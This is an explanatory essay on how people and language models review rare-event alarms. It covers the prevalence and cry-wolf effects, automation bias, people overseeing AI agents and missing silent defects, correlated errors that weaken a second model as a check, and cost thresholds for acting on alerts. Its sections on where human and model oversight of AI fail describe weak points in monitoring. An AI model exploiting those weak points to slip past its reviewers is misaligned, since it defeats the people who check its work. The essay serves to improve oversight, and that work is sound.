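In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for targets in a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

The reviewer in the detector example sees almost the same mix, since only 1 in 102 flagged cases is real. If that reviewer also missed 30% of real threats, they would miss three of the ten that the detector caught. Reading an alert is not the same task as searching an image, so the exact miss rate may differ.

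Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to leave the base rate almost unchanged. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. The hospital's readers had missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work than these six did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that US airport screeners show the same effect.

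The prevalence effect is almost the opposite of base rate neglect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that searchers who rarely find a target become less willing to report one. Some of that caution is justified under Bayes' rule, because an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a weapon when weapons are rare. Searching less carefully is not justified, yet the same review reports that searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

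Adding reviewers can increase the share of threats missed. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. A majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. If three reviewers each independently have a 60% chance of missing a threat, the majority will miss it 65% of the time.

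Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The app mixed in images with known answers and told users whether their labels for those were right. When half of these feedback images showed cancer, instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a similar result. Of the seven attempts it describes to reduce the effect, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

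Asking for probabilities worked better. With feedback at 20%, groups of nine users who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other users gave probabilities, which the researchers corrected for each person's and each group's usual errors. Their groups missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. A security team could copy the method by mixing solved cases into its queue and asking analysts for a probability on every alert. But if only 1 alert in 1,000 were real, those error rates would mean that about 3% of flagged alerts were real.

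Computer advice can also cause reviewers to make mistakes. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, a program marked suspicious areas while people looked for rare cancers. Wrong marks led to more false alarms, whether the marks appeared automatically or people used them to confirm a search.

### After many false alarms

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lower people's trust in an alarm system, so they respond more slowly or less often. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton studied one form of it, "probability matching", in 1995. Layman and Roden's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises later experiments with the same pattern, in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75%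 of the time responded to roughly that share of alarms.

Answering alarms at the same rate as they turn out to be real is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. If 25 out of 100 alarms are real, someone who answers 25 at random will catch only about six of the real ones. If only 1% of alarms were real, people using this strategy would miss 99% of the threats.

Layman and Roden tested whether this happens with security alerts. Their 52 volunteers, recruited mostly through university courses and mailing lists, judged 50 alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. One group saw a set in which half of the alerts were false, and the other saw a set in which 86% were. Nobody learned how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

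| Median result | Half of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83% | 86% |
| Precision | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The lower base rate, rather than worse judgement, accounts for most of the fall in precision. The first group's precision of 80% at even odds implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. With the same ratio, the second group's odds of 7 real alerts to 43 false ones would give a precision of 39%. Both groups classified about three-quarters of their alerts correctly. The extra time was still a drawback. Average recall also fell from 78% to 69%, but chance could explain that difference.

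An hour-long test may be too short to wear people down. Layman and Roden also cite a 2018 study of phishing emails by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people did become worse at spotting malicious emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. The example detector's queue has a similar mix. Such a queue can produce the prevalence effect and the cry-wolf effect together, because when most alarms are false, the people checking them also rarely find a threat.

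Evidence from driving is mixed on whether false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* found that drivers who had received a false warning of an approaching emergency vehicle were slower to move over for the next one, but that two false warnings had no greater effect than one. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which people complied about equally often at different false alarm rates.

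*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres. As they delegated more to language models, they worried less about false alarms and more that they might miss attacks by relying on the models too much.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

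*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest test in a national security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

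People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers about 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures measure how much AI advice influences people, but they don't show how often it misleads them, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

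Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated the two in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. About half of the advice was wrong, so wrong advice misled the cadets about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%.

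The cadets' training may have helped, but the comparison cannot prove it, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that people underuse good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice in total.

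Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel, where *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who co-wrote the study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias. This result concerns willingness to approve strikes rather than accuracy, so it does not show that distrusting the machine led to better decisions.

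People deferred far more in an experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which 359 participants could consult a chatbot while solving problems. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that those who consulted it followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

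The type of participant may explain some of this disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. Effort also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

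The evidence on security analysts and language models is mostly about how analysts use the models. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mainly asked for help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves. The study does not show how often a wrong interpretation affected those decisions.

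### An arrest and an air strike

*AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes how police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps in 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota after an unchecked facial recognition match. She spent more than five months in jail, although she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The software's maker had said that trained investigators must independently corroborate any match. A program that searches billions of photographs is likely to find a lookalike by chance.

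The role of AI is much less clear in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. US forces reportedly used Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, extensively in the war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir disputes that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had released no findings by late November. Public evidence does not establish that anyone neglected a base rate or inferred a false pattern. If the intelligence was out of date, even a careful judgement based on it could have been wrong.

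### Does a written explanation help?

Language models can explain each decision in fluent prose, but reviewers may still miss their mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who reviewed the steps an AI agent had taken. Participants missed small errors that had large effects when they used a long display of steps and summaries. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

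*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The explanation "This login is consistent with business travel" gives an analyst little to check. A link to the employee's hotel booking would be much more useful, because the analyst could confirm the trip in a minute.

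In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information closed the gap between trust in the machine and trust in human officers. That would be an improvement if the extra trust were warranted, but the gap would also close if the information were merely persuasive.

People can also feel that they have checked an agent's work when they haven't tested the part that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, a fault that produced no visible failure. They were often highly confident after missing one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study of this kind with 36 people overseeing a coding agent, and attributes the misses to generic checks that could not reveal the fault. A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks right after a visible failure,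 but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

### When is a reviewer a second test?

A human check improves precision only if it adds information to the machine's verdict. Suppose a triage model escalates one of the example detector's flagged cases, which multiplies the odds of a threat by nine and brings the chance that the threat is real to 8%. The table shows how a reviewer's agreement would change that chance. The last row is only an illustration because it uses acceptance rates from Shaw and Nave's experiment, which tested a different task.

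| Reviewer | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Chance that the case is real |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | – | 8% |
| Judges independently, and is as accurate as the model | 9 | 45% |
| Accepts 92.7% of right verdicts and 79.8% of wrong ones | 1.16 | 9% |

In the last row, an escalation with two signatures is little more reliable than an escalation with one. The approval rate won't reveal this problem, because it is high both when a reviewer agrees with nearly everything and when the model is excellent.

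Seeing an answer first can influence how people read the evidence. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested this with an anchor, a number that pulls people's estimates towards it. Participants saw the anchor either before or after the background information, then made an estimate. Showing the anchor afterwards weakened its effect but did not remove it. On average, estimates moved 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came afterwards.

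*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect with AI summaries of product reviews. Summaries shown before the customers' reviews influenced people's ratings more than summaries shown after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. This suggests that an analyst's screen should show the records first and the model's verdict below them.

In a stricter arrangement, the analyst records a judgement before seeing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it does not guarantee better final answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers but replaced 38 right ones, so the advice left them with nine more errors. Time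 pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also made their own judgments before seeing the advice, and wrong advice still misled some of them. Their error rates were far lower than those in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but the tasks and advice differed too much to attribute this to judging first. None of these experiments measured how many more threats security analysts catch if they judge an alert before seeing a language model's verdict.

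Reviewers who judge an alert before seeing the model's verdict can still repeat its mistakes if the model chose the evidence. Suppose a model searches the wrong hour of a log and writes "no related activity found". An analyst who reads only that summary will probably close the alert for the same reason the model did, even if the verdict is hidden. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Reviewers therefore need the original records and a way to search them again.

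Reviewers who see only escalated alerts cannot catch an attack that the model dismissed. A team could therefore give analysts a random sample of dismissed alerts, mixed with escalated alerts and past cases whose answers are known, and hide the model's verdicts. The known cases would show how often analysts are right when the model is wrong. If the team instead showed analysts the verdict first on a random half of the known cases, comparing the two halves would measure how much seeing it lowers that accuracy.

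## When is a false alarm worth its cost?

Every false alarm takes time and may harm an innocent person, but a missed threat can do far more damage. Whether to act on an alarm therefore depends on how much harm each error would do and how likely the alarm is to be real.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a case is a real threat, F the cost of acting on a harmless case, and M the cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

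p > F / (F + M)

Chowdhury and Tanvir apply this rule to security alerts. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. About 1% of the example detector's alarms are real, so at the lower threshold each deserves a short check.

The odds that one of these alarms is real are 1 to 101, so acting on it makes sense whenever a miss costs more than 101 times as much as a false alarm. A team only needs to know whether the cost ratio exceeds 101, not its exact value. This rule assumes that acting on a real threat prevents all the harm. If investigators recognise only 70% of the real threats they examine, the probability needed to justify acting at a cost ratio of 1,000 rises from 0.10% to 0.14%.

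Chowdhury and Tanvir tested a cut-off of 9.1% instead of the usual 50%, along with recalibrated probabilities and a rule to escalate uncertain alerts. For one conventional classifier, misses fell from 27,400 to 77 while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. They assumed that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but the change would have been worthwhile even if a miss were less bad than a false alarm, because it prevented more than four misses for each false alarm it added. No team facing rare threats will get as good a ratio, because lowering its cut-off adds many false alarms for each extra threat it catches.

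### A separate threshold for each response

The cost of a false alarm depends on how the organisation responds to it. The costs below are invented. One short check costs 1 unit, and missing a real threat costs 1,000.

| Response | Cost if the person is harmless | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Short check of the records | 1 | 0.1% |
| Closing an account | 50 | 4.8% |
| Sending armed officers | 500 | 33% |
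| Arrest | 2,000 | 67% |

An alarm with a 1% chance of being real justifies only the short check. If the check turned up evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, the chance would rise to 8%, which is enough to close the account but not to send armed officers.

Even when the danger is a school shooting, an alarm with a 1% chance of being real may not justify sending armed officers before checking it. If a miss does 100,000 units of harm, the threshold for sending officers rather than doing nothing is 0.5%, but the real alternative is to check first. Suppose that looking at the camera picture, and sending officers only if it shows a gun, would prevent 95% of the harm. Sending them immediately would prevent the other 5%, or 5,000 units, but would do 499 units more harm than checking first whenever the alarm is false. The threshold for skipping the check is then 499/5,499, or 9%. At Kenwood High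 School, security staff needed only to look at the picture to cancel the alarm.

### When a team can't read everything

The rule also works only if the team has time to check every alert above the threshold. Suppose it can check 100 alerts a day but receives 1,100, of which 100 have a 2% chance of being real and 1,000 have a 0.5% chance. If missing a threat is 1,000 times as bad as checking an alert, all 1,100 are worth checking. The team will find an average of two threats a day if it checks the 2% alerts first, but about 0.64 if it checks alerts in the order they arrive.

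When the queue is full, examining a weaker alert takes the place of examining a stronger one. The weaker alert has an expected benefit of 5 (0.5% of 1,000) and the stronger one 20, so the team loses by choosing the weaker alert, even though examining it costs only 1. The main loss from a false alarm is then the threat that the team might have found in the same time. The working threshold here is 2%, the probability of the last alert the team has time for, which is why recall should be measured within an alert budget. The unread alerts are still worth five times what it would cost to check them, which is an argument for hiring more analysts.

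Some alerts also take longer to investigate than others. An analyst who spends an hour on one alert with a 2% chance of being real will find fewer threats on average than one who spends it on six ten-minute alerts with a 0.5% chance each. A team should therefore rank alerts by the harm it expects to prevent per minute of work, not by probability alone.

### What examining a false alarm costs

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) uses US wage data to estimate the hourly cost of security analysts, including benefits, at $59 for junior analysts and $101 for senior ones. It assumes that an alert takes 10, 30 or 60 minutes depending on its severity, based on practitioners' judgement because no standard measure of analysts' effort exists. Together with the paper's assumptions about which analysts handle which alerts, these figures imply a cost of about $10.50 for a low-severity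 alert, $34 for a medium one and $83 for a high one.

Computing adds almost nothing. Canale calculates that every detection method in the simulated company cost less than $0.0003 per million events.

The rarer real threats are, the more it costs to find one by checking every alert. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied an operations centre where true attacks made up 0.01% of alerts (*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*). If an analyst read every alert there at $10.50 each, finding one true attack would cost about $105,000.

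Casoria and colleagues used their estimates to simulate whether language models would save security teams money, and most of the arrangements they modelled did not. Even this result may be optimistic, because they assumed that analysts notice and redo all of a model's wrong answers. Their figures imply that analysts' work on 1,000 incoming alerts costs about $4,800 a day. If a model halved that cost and a missed attack cost $1 million, one extra miss every 14 months would cancel the savings.

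The most detailed measurement comes from gunshot detection, which involves no language model. ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect possible gunfire, and the company's staff listen to each recording before alerting the police. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* matched the police log of alerts with public records of when officers closed each call. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings (13%). They spent an average of 32 minutes on each of 771 alerts for which they found no evidence of a shooting, and 20 minutes on each of 47 that proved unfounded. Officers spent 426.9 hours on these two groups of alerts, or 3.5 hours for every confirmed shooting, and twice that if two officers went to each call.

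The police rightly object that a lack of evidence at the scene doesn't prove that nobody fired a gun, but they do not track whether later evidence confirms a shooting. These hours also leave out a benefit of the alerts, which brought officers to the scene 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner than 911 calls about outdoor gunfire did.

The police department's contract with the company paid no attention to false alarms. It set a target of 90% for

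alerts / (alerts + known misses)

This formula counts every alert as a success, so false alarms raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, 105 alerts and 30 known misses gave a score of 78%. Another 100 false alarms would have raised it to 87%. If 13% of the 105 alerts were confirmed shootings, the citywide rate in June 2023, the system caught about 14 of 44 known shootings.

### Costs that the budget leaves out

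An organisation that counts only its own expenses will set its threshold too low. In the table of responses, closing a harmless customer's account costs 50. If the bank bears 5 of that and the customer, who can't pay rent that month, bears 45, a bank that counts only its own share will set the threshold at 0.5% instead of 4.8%. Michigan's unemployment agency similarly saved staff time by automating fraud decisions, while honest claimants paid the fines.

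False alarms can also harm people unconnected to the case. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) used the spread of ShotSpotter across Chicago's police districts to measure its effect on the response to other emergencies. Once officers had gunshot alerts to answer, dispatchers took 23% longer to send them to 911 calls, and officers took 13% longer to arrive. Officers also became less likely to make an arrest.

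Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. According to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, response times for the most urgent calls then fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that had had sensors, about twice the drop elsewhere. *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, a reply from SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, objects that a before-and-after comparison does not show cause. The objection is fair, and because times fell everywhere, ShotSpotter's removal can explain at most about half of the 4.2 minutes. Topper and Ferrazares's study is stronger evidence because it used differences in when districts got the system.

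False alarms can cause missed threats by tiring reviewers and by leading analysts to narrow the detection rules. When a rule is too noisy, analysts often add an exclusion that stops it from firing in a particular situation. *The Exclusion Ratchet* traced such exclusions through nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular kind of attack. Of the exclusions based on a file's name or location, 64% would let an attacker avoid the alarm by choosing the right filename. Each exclusion may have been sensible when it was written, but any attack it hides should be counted among the harms of the original false alarms.

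### Does a second model count as a second test?

When two independent checks agree, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two checks with a ratio of 9 each give a combined ratio of 81. Two language models that read the same file give a lower combined ratio, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checks share a false alarm. If their false-positive rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of harmless cases that both flag is

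p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies the formula to two models that check the example detector's alarms, about 1% of which are real. Each model has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and their misses are assumed to be as correlated as their false alarms.

| Correlation between errors | Harmless cases that both flag | Likelihood ratio when both flag a case | Chance that the case is real |
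|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 81 | 45% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 25 | 20% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 20 | 16% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 9 | 8% |

The two middle values are average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured when 15 open models judged factual claims. They inferred each model's judgement from its internal activations. The average was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

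Choosing a model from another family to make a check more independent barely reduced shared errors. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another way of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the correlation between models.

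Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" here means that they disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent, but that figure comes from drawing answers at random from the annotators' pooled responses, not from following individual people.

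The problem may grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Even if they agreed because some wrong answers are tempting to any reader, a second model would be no more useful as a check.

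Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a group fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. No vote can catch an attack that every model misses. A vote can also reject the right answer when only a few models have it. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

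Showing the second model the first one's verdict can make the problem worse. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model is more likely to adopt another system's wrong answer if that answer resembles a mistake the model would make itself.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A team could ask each model separately whether an alert is an attack and whether it is harmless. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. In their tests on factual claims, this kind of check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. In the rest, both models were consistently wrong, so their answers contained no contradiction.

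For a download at 3 a.m., calling the employee or checking the building's door records would be a better second test than having another model read the same file.

### Finding the threats that a team closed

Teams need their real error rates to apply any of these rules, and they can estimate how many threats they miss only by investigating a random sample of the cases they closed. If 1 closed case in 1,000 is a missed threat, a sample of n cases has a 0.999ⁿ chance of containing none, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases. With k misses in the sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimate, so measuring the rate to within about 50% takes around 15 misses, or 15,000 cases.

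| Goal | Closed cases to investigate | Cost at $10.50 each |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one miss | 3,000 | $31,500 |
| The miss rate to within about half | 15,400 | $162,000 |
| The miss rate to within about a fifth | 96,000 | $1 million |

These figures assume that investigators recognise every threat in the sample. If they recognise only 70% in a ten-minute check, the first goal takes about 4,300 cases. Finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 suggests only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, not that it is zero.

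A team's recall can be poor even when very few of the alerts it closes are real threats, as Axelsson warned. Suppose a team receives 100,000 alerts, escalates 1,000 of them and finds 50 real threats. If 1 in 1,000 of the 99,000 closed alerts is also real, the team has missed 99 threats and its recall is only 34% (50 of 149).

A team can find missed threats with fewer reviews by sampling more heavily from the alerts most likely to contain them. Suppose that 100,000 closed alerts contain 100 missed threats, 80 of them among the 10,000 alerts that the model closed with the lowest confidence. A sample of 3,000 from that group would contain about 24 missed threats, compared with 3 in a sample of the same size from all closed alerts. The team must then weight each group's results by the group's size to estimate the overall rate of missed threats. It should still sample alerts that the model closed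 with high confidence, because a model can be wrong about a new kind of attack even when its confidence is high.

A team has to rely on tests for a system that isn't in use yet. It should recalculate the precision for its own base rate and include harmless cases that resemble attacks, since those are what a detector passes on. Begimher and colleagues built such cases from legitimate activity, such as administrators' work that matches an attack pattern or access by a partner company. Amazon's agent cleared 73% of them overall, but the share ranged from 83% for cases about misconfigured systems to 48% for cases about malicious files. A company that mostly receives alerts about suspicious files would therefore get about twice as many false alarms per harmless alert as it would expect from the overall figure.

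### Can anyone put a price on a death?

The cost rule puts every harm on one scale. The usual defence is that any threshold already trades missed attacks against false alarms, even if nobody states the rate, though many people would object that a death and a wrongful arrest have no common unit. Acting once the probability of an attack reaches t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A police force that makes arrests at 5% treats a missed attack as 19 times as bad as a wrongful arrest. Canale's reward scheme, which favoured closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack, implied that a missed attack was only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

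A test score can also include an unstated judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Begimher and colleagues combine the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless cases cleared into one score, giving the first nine times the weight of the second. When the two shares are equal, one extra percentage point of attacks caught is worth nine points of harmless cases cleared. In their test, where 60% of cases were attacks, a miss therefore counts about 6 times as much as a false alarm. In a queue where 1 alert in 1,000 is real, it would count about 9,000 times as much under the same score.

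This reply shows that officials can't avoid the trade-off, but not that they should settle it by adding up costs. Someone may believe that the police should never arrest a person because of a statistical resemblance, however many attacks such arrests would prevent. An organisation can respect that view by ruling out some responses unless the evidence meets a fixed standard, and using the cost rule only to choose among the rest. It can also report the harms separately, for example as the number of innocent people officers would visit for each attacker they found, and leave the judgement to people who answer to the public.
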